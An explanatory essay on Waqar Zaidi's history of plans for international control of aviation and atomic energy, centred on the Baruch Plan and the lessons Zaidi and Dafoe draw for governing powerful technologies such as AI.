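# Waqar Zaidi on the Baruch Plan and its lessons for the international control of AI

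## Who is Waqar Zaidi, and what does the book on technology and world order argue?

Waqar Zaidi is a historian of technology at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan. He writes about failed twentieth-century plans to transfer control of powerful inventions, first the aeroplane and then atomic energy, from governments to international bodies. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that might steer artificial intelligence, read him partly because some of them want similar international control of AI, and he has studied the earlier attempts in the archives.

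In the 1940s, "international control" of atomic energy meant regulating the weapons, and the science, materials and plants behind them, by treaty or through an international organisation. The most famous version is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in June 1946. It would have put an international authority in charge of dangerous atomic work and stopped the great powers from vetoing the punishment of violators. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed, and the arms race went ahead.

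Zaidi took a first degree in physics at Oxford before turning to history at Imperial College London, where he finished a master's degree in 2004 and a doctorate in 2008, according to *International Scholar Waqar Zaidi*, a notice from the Society for the History of Technology. His supervisor was David Edgerton, who wrote *Warfare State*, a history of Britain. Edgerton's influence shows in Zaidi's account of internationalists, who favour bombers much more than their reputation suggests. Zaidi has taught at LUMS, in Lahore, since 2013. The university's profile, *Dr. Waqar Zaidi*, lists AI last among his research interests, after aviation, atomic energy and arms control, and his publications reflect that order. He has written on American aid to Thai and Pakistani civil aviation, and on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists met during the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons.

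Zaidi's one long work for an AI institute is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a report on the lessons of the Baruch Plan, written with Allan Dafoe. Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI lists Zaidi as an affiliate, with a current project on civil aviation and the Cold War in West Asia. Zaidi wrote his book, published the same year as the report, alone. It grew out of his doctorate, though he thanks Dafoe and three others at the centre in the acknowledgements.

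### A belief older than the bomb

Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* opens with a lecture that David Lilienthal gave at Princeton in February 1963, not long after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lilienthal had been the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission and had helped to shape American policy on the bomb. He told his audience that he and his colleagues had followed a myth. They had assumed that such a great break in science needed an equally great break in politics, a single "Grand Solution", which they took to be international control. Lilienthal had since come to think that atomic energy was never a single problem.

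Lilienthal blamed an obsession with the atom. Zaidi looks further back. British and American internationalists had been reasoning in the same way about the aeroplane since the 1920s, he argues, and after August 1945 they carried the reasoning across. (He also thinks Lilienthal made the plans sound more uniform than they were. Their proposers had different political aims, and lobbying, election-year politics and the state of each country's aircraft and atomic industries all left marks on the drafts.)

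Zaidi calls this reasoning technological internationalism, the belief that a technology placed under international bodies could secure peace between states. It combines liberal internationalism with a faith in modern machines and the experts who understood them. Liberal internationalism, the conviction behind the League of Nations and later the United Nations, held that states needed more common organisation and were already building it. The two beliefs reinforced each other. Aeroplanes made a new world organisation necessary, because they crossed frontiers so easily, and also possible, because an organisation with aeroplanes could enforce its decisions. So these internationalists mostly wanted to use the technology they feared rather than ban it.

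Historians have tended to class supporters of the League with the peace movement, but Zaidi finds that they designed military organisations. He describes their outlook as a kind of liberal militarism. They trusted advanced weapons rather than mass armies, and hoped these would avoid casualties abroad and militarism at home. Britain already used aircraft to police parts of its empire, and Zaidi writes that most observers thought the method cheap and effective. Internationalists hoped to apply it to Europe. In the 1920s, campaigners such as Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician, and David Davies, a wealthy Welsh Liberal, looked for broader answers than cutting armaments alone. Zaidi (2021), in *Controlling Scientific War*, credits that search with changing the meaning of disarmament, which came to be seen as a job for a strong international body that could police the result.

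The internationalists used an analogy with domestic law to justify keeping the peace with a weapon built to destroy cities. A policeman who uses force on a criminal is not waging war on him, so they argued that a bombing raid under international authority would count as police action. How convincing people find this argument probably depends on whether they expect to be the ones doing the policing.

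### The air force and the airline

By the early 1930s the boldest plans called for an international air force to enforce collective security and for the internationalisation of civil aviation. Supporters thought that trade and communication by air would bind nations together. They also argued that a state could turn its large civil aircraft into bombers, which Zaidi calls convertibility.

If a treaty abolished bombers but left airlines alone, the country with the biggest airline would have the most potential bombers, along with crews to fly them, and the states that had disarmed honestly would be at its mercy. A ban limited to military aircraft might therefore be worse than no ban, so control had to cover civil aviation too. This worry proved partly justified in Germany, which was barred from having an air force after the First World War but legally built up its civil aviation and drew on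 those aircraft and personnel when it rearmed. The problem is now called "dual use", and the index to *Technological Internationalism and World Order* redirects readers from dual-use technology to convertibility.

The French scheme of 1932 is a good example of this in practice. In February of that year the League opened a disarmament conference at Geneva, and within days André Tardieu, the French war minister, presented a plan. Zaidi (2021) describes the proposals around the conference in *Technological Internationalism*, a short piece for his publisher's blog. States would hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League and keep only light aircraft. The League would create its own airline and air force, and would use the air force to enforce international law and police arms control. *The Economist* was wary of French ambitions but in February 1933 still called the case for internationalisation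 "overwhelming", as the legal scholar Chesterman (2025) quotes in *Silicon Sovereigns*.

Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, the talks faded out the following year, and the League never got its air force. The campaigners kept going. Zaidi (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, finds that they had grown more warlike by the middle of the decade, as the fascist powers became a threat, and were more willing to see bombing used to defend the League's order.

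Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, traces the idea's popularity in Britain to an old liberal belief that international law could prevent war, combined with a new theory that no defence against the bomber was possible. Zaidi sees in the plans a national enthusiasm for flying and pride in British aerial and scientific strength, and not simply a fear of bombing or of German aviation. The proposed air force fits both explanations, because someone who thought the bomber unstoppable would want a League able to bomb back, and so would someone who just admired bombers. The proposed airline is better evidence for Zaidi, at least where its supporters praised it for what it would do for commerce and not only as a way to put aircraft that could be converted into bombers under international control.

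Internationalist proposals also served national interests, most plainly in the wartime plans for civil aviation. The British Labour Party's pamphlet *Wings for Peace* called for a powerful international organisation to manage the world's air routes after the war. Zaidi shows that the British proposals were also meant to protect British aviation and limit the spread of American airlines. Most American internationalists sided with their own officials and industry, and argued that because flying was global it needed very little regulation. The organisation that governments set up at Chicago in late 1944 makes rules for civil aviation but owns no airline.

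A country that is ahead in a technology may still propose international control of it. The United States did so for atomic energy in 1946, when it had the only atomic bombs in the world. In aviation in 1944, by contrast, the country that was behind asked for control and the country that was ahead asked for freedom.

The international air force had a similar end. British and American planners revived the idea during the war to give the new United Nations some enforcement power, and Zaidi sees it surviving in Article 45 of the UN Charter. Under that article, members are to keep national air contingents ready for joint action, which falls far short of an air force belonging to the UN. Even these contingents depended on agreements between member states and the Security Council, and Chesterman points out that no state has ever concluded one.

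### From aviation to atomic energy

Zaidi's main historical claim is that the aeroplane laid the foundation for how internationalists responded to the atomic bomb. Earlier accounts mostly credited the bomb itself and the scientists who built it and then campaigned for its control.

Much of the evidence for continuity comes from people and organisations. In Zaidi's account, James T. Shotwell of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foundation, advocated an international air force during the war and afterwards became a central figure in the endowment's work on atomic control. Clark Eichelberger, another American campaigner, made the same move. In Britain, the New Commonwealth Society called for an international police force in the 1930s and took up atomic energy after 1945. Zaidi argues that long-established bodies like this one did more than the scientists' associations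 to spread the proposals in Britain.

Some of the content also carried over, including the trust in experts and the international air police, which would now have atomic bombs to drop. People had once hoped that an Aerial Board of Control would solve the problem of security, and they now hoped the same of an Atomic Development Authority, the body at the centre of the American plans of 1946. Zaidi notes that the people recommending government by experts were often experts themselves, and that atomic scientists and scholars of international relations used international control, among other things, to promote themselves.

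This argument is persuasive about the campaigners, but less persuasive about the official American plan, which a government committee and its consultants wrote for their own reasons. A shared way of thinking does not prove that the Baruch Plan would have been different if nobody had proposed an air force for the League. Still, the claim matters to anyone who wants to use the history. If Zaidi is right, 1946 was at least the second time that internationalists had declared a technology so revolutionary that only a revolutionary institution could manage it, and the second time that governments had declined to build the institution.

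### Reception

The book won the 2022 Turriano Prize of the International Committee for the History of Technology. Fundación Juanelo Turriano's *Turriano-ICOHTEC Prize* (2022), the sponsor's notice, describes it as a prize for young historians, so LUMS slightly overstates it as a prize for the best book in the field. Zaidi shared the prize with Sébastien Pautet, who had written a dissertation on France and China. Because of the pandemic, there were only twelve eligible entries, about a third of the usual number, according to the jury's report, ICOHTEC (2022). The jury warmly praised Zaidi for joining the history of technology to the history of international relations, and called the book the study of a failure that bears on "an ongoing challenge". The historian Adam Tooze calls it "brilliantly original" on the publisher's page for the book, where criticism is unlikely to appear.

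Simon Chesterman, a professor of law at the National University of Singapore, reviewed the book for its bearing on AI. His essay circulated as a working paper in May 2025, and the final version, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), also covers two other books on technology and power. He finds Zaidi's focus narrow. The book has no programme for AI, and Chesterman reports that the term "artificial intelligence" occurs only once, on the last page, where Zaidi writes in a single sentence that AI, like aviation and atomic energy before it, offers economic growth, arms races "and possibly the extinction of the human race".

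The application to AI is therefore Chesterman's. He sees the old belief at work again in proposals that a body of global experts should govern AI, and he doubts that the nuclear comparison supports them. Nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that needs particular materials, while "AI" is a loose term for things with countless uses. Atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. That expectation fits the use of AI better than the training of the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. He also sees no political appetite for anything like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear activity. He notes that UN members did not mention an agency in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and called instead for a proposal for an office that would use existing resources to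 coordinate the UN system's work on AI. Chesterman had himself published a case for an international AI agency in 2021.

His best point is about who owns the technology. In 1946 the American government owned its atomic bombs and could at least offer to give them up. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and the UN is an organization of states that has never been comfortable involving companies. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in March 2024, it could only encourage the private sector to obey the law.

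Chesterman thinks the biggest difference may be that AI has had no visible catastrophe like Hiroshima to frighten governments into acting. Zaidi's history only partly supports this. The Geneva plans failed before the worst bombing of cities, when the catastrophe was still mostly imagined, but the Baruch Plan also failed, even though it came ten months after Hiroshima.

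## What was proposed for the control of atomic energy, and why did it fail?

Between 1944 and 1946, the idea of international control grew from a private warning by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr into two rival official plans. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, identify seven proposals. Five came from inside the American government, one from Bohr and one from the Soviet Union.

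### From Bohr to the Moscow conference

Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, a year before Hiroshima. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks before an arms race started. In his memorandum of July 1944, he asked for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He did not address inspection, raw materials or what to do with existing weapons. Bohr left Roosevelt thinking he had impressed him, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

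That September two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James B. Conant, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They expected other countries to catch up within four years and did not think the United States could monopolise the world's raw materials. They therefore recommended sharing the science, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections.

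In November 1945 Bush proposed a fuller plan, to be carried out in stages. First, a UN agency would spread scientific information and give foreign scientists access to basic research. Then UN inspectors would start work while countries gradually disclosed their materials and plants, and finally their most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

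James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had found that the bomb gave him little leverage over Soviet diplomats, and he took up Bush's plan. In December a committee under two of his officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, made it State Department policy with one important change, which allowed a new stage to begin before the last one was complete. Byrnes took this plan to a conference in Moscow but left out key passages on stages. This angered President Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a Library of Congress study written for Congress, Moscow accepted that control would come in stages, and in return the West accepted close ties between the new UN commission and the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The two sides spent the next year fighting over both terms.

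### The three plans of 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote much of it.

The consultants began by objecting to inspection. Peaceful and military atomic work use the same mines and many of the same plants, so an inspector who found a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Inspecting every step from mine to finished product would also take a great many highly trained people, who would struggle to keep up with the science and whose presence any country would resent.

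The consultants proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority be allowed to own uranium mines and plutonium-producing reactors. Any national mine or reactor would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to judge a government's intentions. The Authority would also do research, even on weapons, so that it could recognise new dangers and attract good scientists. It would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. If a government did seize a plant, the consultants estimated that it would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, leaving other countries time to respond.

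Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to represent the United States at the UNAEC, thought a warning was not enough. He kept the Authority, but added punishment for violations and removed the veto. He also made concessions to mining companies, which disliked international ownership, and to a mining engineer on his own team who doubted that any one body could manage all the world's deposits. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied for his government five days after Baruch's speech.

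| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (14 June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (19 June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns mines and plants? | The Authority owns all uranium and thorium mines and all dangerous plants. States may run "safe" reactors under licence. | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants. National and private mines carry on under its control. | States keep both. |
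| Who inspects? | The Authority, mostly to survey raw materials and check licensed plants. | The Authority, with free access for its inspectors. | No inspectorate yet. A committee would look into compliance. |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At the end of the stages, on a date left to negotiation. | Once effective control exists, with no date set. | Within three months of the treaty taking effect. |
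| What happens to violators? | No fixed penalty. Other states get a warning and may go to war. | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", up to war. | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws. |
| Does the veto apply? | The consultants left this open. | Not to the punishment of violators. | Yes, to all atomic matters. |

The Gromyko Plan had little substance by comparison. Joseph Nogee, whose 1961 book on Soviet policy Wu quotes, considered it "no plan at all", just a few principles and a proposal for committees. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but almost nothing on hidden ones, which were the Americans' concern.

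### Denaturing

The consultants knew that no government would hand over every reactor, so they needed a fuel that could run a power station but not a bomb. Oppenheimer proposed denaturing, in which the Authority would mix the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element before giving the fuel to a state. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. States could keep reactors that ran on denatured fuel, and the Authority would have to own only the dangerous part of the industry.

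However, other methods can separate isotopes, and the wartime plant at Oak Ridge had separated uranium isotopes on an industrial scale. The consultants admitted that removing the denaturant would take a complex installation, but a smaller one than Oak Ridge. They vouched for denatured fuel only against the bomb-making methods "we now know". Other scientists attacked the idea of denaturing within weeks. Baruch told the UNAEC that the public overestimated it, and the commission would allow for it only if it proved feasible. A quarter of a century later, Wu noted that nobody had demonstrated it in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative fix and think people could plausibly have foreseen its failure.

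Without denaturing, either the Authority has to run every power station in the world or inspectors have to do the job the consultants thought inspectors could not do. The plan also depended on uranium being scarce, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much ore that controlling the mines no longer looked workable, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos. So the scheme would probably have needed redesigning within about ten years even if Stalin had signed it.

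### Who goes first?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", which normally means it had several causes, each of which would have been enough. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. Their eighth lesson is that agreement on a workable scheme is hard to reach even when the political mood is good and the negotiators are willing to compromise.

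The Baruch Plan would have been carried out in stages, starting with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would reveal nothing comparable. Once Washington had the results, it could have withdrawn, having learned a great deal while giving up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this option as a hidden American veto.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, had made the same objection in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". The letter leaked in September, and two days later Truman asked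 for Wallace's resignation.

The survey of raw materials predates Baruch's plan, although Zaidi and Dafoe treat it as a feature of that plan. Wu shows that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had already made it the necessary first step, because an authority cannot control uranium it does not know about. Acheson sincerely wanted an agreement, but he also saw the early stages as a test, and there would be no second stage if the first revealed bad faith. The imbalance was therefore already present in the friendlier Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and a more conciliatory negotiator than Baruch would have inherited it.

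Gromyko's proposed order of events had the opposite fault. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months, and a second agreement would then set up a system of control. The Soviet side conceded that nobody could guarantee this second agreement. Bush had already explained that Washington could not accept anything like this because it had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large land forces.

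It is hard to see a fair order for the two sides' concessions. The Americans would still know how to build a bomb after dismantling one, but once the Soviets had revealed where a mine was, they could not make its location secret again.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Any scheme also needed monitoring, which involves what Zaidi and Dafoe, following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, call a transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to rule out a secret weapons programme, but what they see may also help an enemy plan an attack. If one side needs to see more to be reassured than the other can safely show, no deal is possible.

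In 1946, inspectors needed the right to go almost anywhere to catch hidden plants, but Stalin's government hardly let foreigners travel at all. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought the government was less afraid of exposing the police state, which was common knowledge by then, than of exposing how weak the war had left the country. The government also had reason to fear bombing. Several American generals favoured striking the Soviet programme before it produced a weapon, and one obstacle was that planners did not know where the targets were, which an honest inspection would have revealed.

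Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. That seems right for the 1940s, when checking a site meant sending people to it. Summerscales notes that the trade-off eased later, once satellites, seismic stations and air sampling allowed monitoring from a distance.

### How much did either side want a deal?

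American support for international control was wide but weak. The bomb compensated for a shrinking army, and many officials hoped that it would win them concessions elsewhere. They also expected to keep their lead for years. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually guessed twenty. Baruch's team considered its plan the most that the country could safely offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one. "After all, we've got it and they haven't", Baruch remarked, as quoted in *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005). Truman wrote to him that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. American officials argued among themselves about the veto, but according to OSTI's *international control*, a Department of Energy history, they never considered concessions on the overall proposal.

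In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. His cables from late 1946, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), show that the Soviet position on verification softened somewhat. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved the suggestion two days later.

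Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted a treaty. Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political advantage from their monopoly, and a sensible-looking alternative helped him do that. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was a participant speaking in hindsight, but his account is consistent with the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb.

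### The fight over the veto

Much of the public argument was about the veto, which Baruch's critics thought was irrelevant. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all made roughly the same case. If the Soviet Union seized one of the Authority's plants and vetoed a response in the Security Council, the other signatories would still be free to act, and even to declare war. If it had no veto, the Council could vote for punishment, but somebody would still have to go to war to carry it out.

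Baruch replied that there would be no time for debate: "To delay may be to die." His position reversed American policy from 1945, when the United States had insisted on a veto so that nobody could send its troops to war without its consent. In a memorandum, his own delegation had suggested that the treaty could count certain preparations for an atomic attack as an "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence. That would have given Baruch much of what he wanted without changing the veto. But he had told the American public that abolishing the veto in atomic matters was essential, which made it hard for him to back down.

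Wu thinks Baruch missed a chance to bargain. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and nobody explored what those cases might be. She blames Baruch's stubbornness, but he had resigned that January, so his successors must share the blame. The timing also weakens the idea that Baruch's vanity alone lost the treaty.

The UNAEC adopted its first report, based largely on the American proposals, at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway and Wu both place it in the commission, which sent the report to the Council on 31 December. Zaidi and Dafoe also date Baruch's early talks with the Soviets to June–September 1945, before the commission existed, but the year should be 1946. The Soviet Union cast its veto only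 in the summer of 1948, when the Council considered the commission's reports. By the time the commission stopped work in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### The risks of talking

Zaidi and Dafoe's ninth lesson is that attempts at cooperation are themselves risky. An American official in 1946 could worry that the bomb would lose its diplomatic force during talks, or that negotiators might reveal the secret effort to buy up the world's uranium or how few bombs there were (about seven at the end of that year). Technical details could help Soviet engineers, who were still struggling with their first experimental reactor. Talks could also offend allies, as Byrnes had already offended Britain and France by dealing directly with Moscow. And if the public came to expect an agreement and none arrived, the administration would want somebody else to take the blame.

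Soviet officials had reason to fear that bombers might follow the survey and that foreign inspectors might weaken the regime's hold on the country. They also could not expect a neutral authority. Skobel'tsyn thought that any international authority would probably be American in practice, and the ten votes in December suggest why. Each side also risked weakening its bargaining position by offering cooperation first, as the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman did in late 1945.

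### Could it have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that only a very different world could have produced international control. They suggest five possibilities:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
- The two powers have fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and atomic strength, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
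- Policymakers look much further ahead, or are far more afraid of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

The last would be control by one country without an agreement. Only the fourth depends mainly on what people believed, so it is the one advocates might have hoped to bring about.

Others put more of the blame on choices that governments could have made differently. Wu accepts that the American and Soviet positions were irreconcilable at the time, but she gives more weight to how the United States designed its offer. In her account, American policymakers built their diplomacy around what the physics required and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union would need before it could sign. In 1948, Oppenheimer mainly blamed Soviet non-cooperation, but he also thought the Americans should have approached Soviet leaders directly, at the highest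 level, instead of relying on UN forums.

The essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that Stimson and Acheson's approach might well have produced an agreement. In September 1945 Stimson proposed a simple covenant in which the West would share peaceful atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb, in exchange for the Soviet Union not developing atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe think the proposal was poorly worked out, because it had no safeguards or penalties.

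The timing also counts against it, since Stalin had started his crash programme the month before. After that, a better American offer could probably have changed little beyond the tone of the talks. So "overdetermined" is a reasonable verdict on 1946, although Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they had far less historical work to use for the Soviet side. The verdict is less secure for 1944, when Bohr wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone had used it. Soviet spies were already at work, so the news might not have surprised Stalin, but he would at least have heard it from Roosevelt.

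## What lessons do Zaidi and Dafoe draw?

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their report for people who may have to govern other dangerous technologies, and arranged it by lesson so that readers could skip the history. The introduction lists nine lessons, and a tenth, on preventive strikes, appears only in the body.

1. Radical proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy.
2. People support or oppose international control for different reasons, and their views shift.
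3. Realists may support it, and may be crucial to making it policy.
4. Secrecy and security will play a central part in the discussion.
5. Public opinion will have a powerful effect.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive.
7. Governments mostly muddle through, under heavy pressure from domestic politics.
8. Agreement on a workable scheme is hard to reach.
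9. Trying to cooperate carries risks of its own.
10. Even preventive war may gain support.

Two of the lessons, that agreement is difficult and that talks carry risks, concern bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union. The others are mostly about the US government and how it came to propose giving up the bomb when no other country had it.

### How a radical plan gained ground

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own mines and reactors on its members' soil, which was more intrusive than anything the UN Charter imposed. Zaidi and Dafoe give four reasons why the report gained support anyway. People expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future war, while many also hoped for cheap electricity and new medicines. They had just lived through a war that seemed to prove that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already founding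 new institutions, such as the UN and the Bretton Woods system for managing the world economy. The scientists who had built the bomb also supported the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a spectacular technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs widen the range of policies that politicians will consider. Zaidi's work on aviation suggests that the conditions need not be so extreme. The French plan of 1932 came fourteen years after the First World War, and no new weapon had shocked people. So governments may negotiate over radical proposals more often than the atomic case implies, but negotiation doesn't bring those proposals much closer to adoption.

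The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also had sponsors who appealed to different groups. Acheson brought much of the State Department, Lilienthal brought New Deal liberals, and Oppenheimer brought the scientists. In contrast, Byrnes shut powerful and sceptical members of Congress out of his atomic diplomacy in late 1945, and they undermined it. Zaidi and Dafoe advise building a coalition around several agendas and finding a "political entrepreneur" who can hold it together.

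### Stimson and the officials about to retire

Coalitions are hard to hold together partly because members change their minds. Stimson held four positions in nine months. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union nothing without a real concession in return, such as a freer political system. In June 1945 he thought the concession might be international control itself, or a settlement in Eastern Europe. In July he wanted to make liberalisation a precondition, but by September he had dropped that condition.

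Stimson explained the last change in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). He thought a demand for internal reform would cause enough resentment to make an agreement less likely, and that Soviet suspicion would grow if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British, and offer to stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would also impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three countries would use one unless all three governments agreed, which would have given Stalin a veto over the use of the American bomb.

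Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that Stimson's coming retirement contributed to his conversion, because he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. When a policy needs an idealist to enact it, they suggest looking to officials who are about to leave office.

The evidence for this is thin. The memorandum presents the change as a judgement about what would work on Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe's other example is Byrnes, who they say set up the State Department committee as one of his "final acts" after a demotion in December 1945. But their appendix lists him as Secretary of State until January 1947, and elsewhere they say he set up the committee to try to keep atomic policy away from Congress. A departing official also can't stay to defend the idea. Stimson put his proposal to the Cabinet just before he retired, and some of those present left thinking he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

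### What realists wanted from the plan

A realist, in the report's sense, sees international relations in terms of power and national interest. Realists were a minority among the influential supporters of international control, but several held high office. They doubted the Baruch Plan but had reasons to support it. The public wanted action on the bomb, and negotiating would look like action. If the talks failed, they could blame the Soviet Union. The plan also conceded so little that it seemed safe.

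Their support didn't last. Historians now think that Baruch was at best weakly committed to an agreement, and he gave up hope once the talks stalled. Truman had a proposal drawn up but lost interest by the middle of 1946, when he decided that concessions would not moderate Soviet foreign policy. In January 1946, Groves had told Congress that the only choices were an enforceable agreement outlawing atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its allies. He was already working hard on supremacy by trying to corner the world's uranium.

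Realists felt little urgency because they thought the war had left the Soviet Union too poor to build a bomb soon. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft of the report, checked this with a rough calculation. Soviet national output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so a project of that size spread over four years would have taken less than 2 per cent of output a year.

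Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that international control could not have become American policy without people like Baruch and Truman. But the terms that won their support also made the plan less acceptable to the Soviet Union, so their support helped get a plan adopted more than it improved the chances of a treaty.

### Groves and the cost of secrecy

Groves decided who knew what inside the Manhattan Project, and he used this to gain influence over policy. He could win an argument by pointing out that his opponent hadn't seen the secret information. He nearly got his own advisers appointed in place of Lilienthal's consultants. He also portrayed critics, including Bohr and Oppenheimer, as careless with secrets or worse.

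Groves's most damaging claim was his forecast that the Soviet Union would take twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant's forecast was much closer, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe the secrecy rules stifled people who disagreed with Groves.

Groves did not consistently estimate twenty years. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin finds that Groves guessed about ten years in September 1945, five to twenty in October, and fifteen to twenty in November. Gordin does confirm that people with more access to secrets tended to guess longer. Groves knew, as most commentators did not, that a trust set up by the United States and Britain controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Hardly anyone had prospected for uranium before the war, so the known supply was a poor guide to the total, and the trust's share was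 less decisive than it looked. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing for the public in 1946, guessed five years and were only two years out.

Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the United States misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, because American intelligence had good evidence and set it aside. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany, which in early 1947 was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was in producing uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons of it a month. CIA analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union lacked the ore. Five days before the first Soviet test, their "most probable date" was still mid-1953.

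Gordin also thinks the physicists' estimate was closer partly by luck. The shortage of ore and the ruined industry slowed the Soviet project, as Groves had expected, but nobody had allowed for how hard Stalin would drive the economy to overcome them. A more open debate would probably have shortened the official estimate, but it might not have improved the reasoning.

Secrecy also kept military planners from learning how many bombs they had. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The United States had about seven at the end of that year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* also gives a total of 196 bombs, but for 20 cities, and reports that the planners had no reliable information about the stockpile. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the 196 in one place as a requirement and in another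 as the number the planners thought they had. If it was a requirement, the gap is less absurd, since planners often ask for weapons that don't exist yet. But even Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise governments to think hard before making more things secret, to use other institutions to counterbalance the people who guard the secrets, and to bring technical experts into strategic decisions. They acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation, because leaders can make gestures in private that a hawkish public would punish.

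Openness also had drawbacks. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked and how the project had developed it. Groves supported publication and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

### The public and the atomic scientists

Public opinion pulled American policy both toward and away from international control. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and support for sharing anything fell. Groves may have been the source of some of these stories, although historians also suspect the FBI. Many Americans believed that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret" that a spy could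 steal. Scientists kept explaining, without much effect, that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial.

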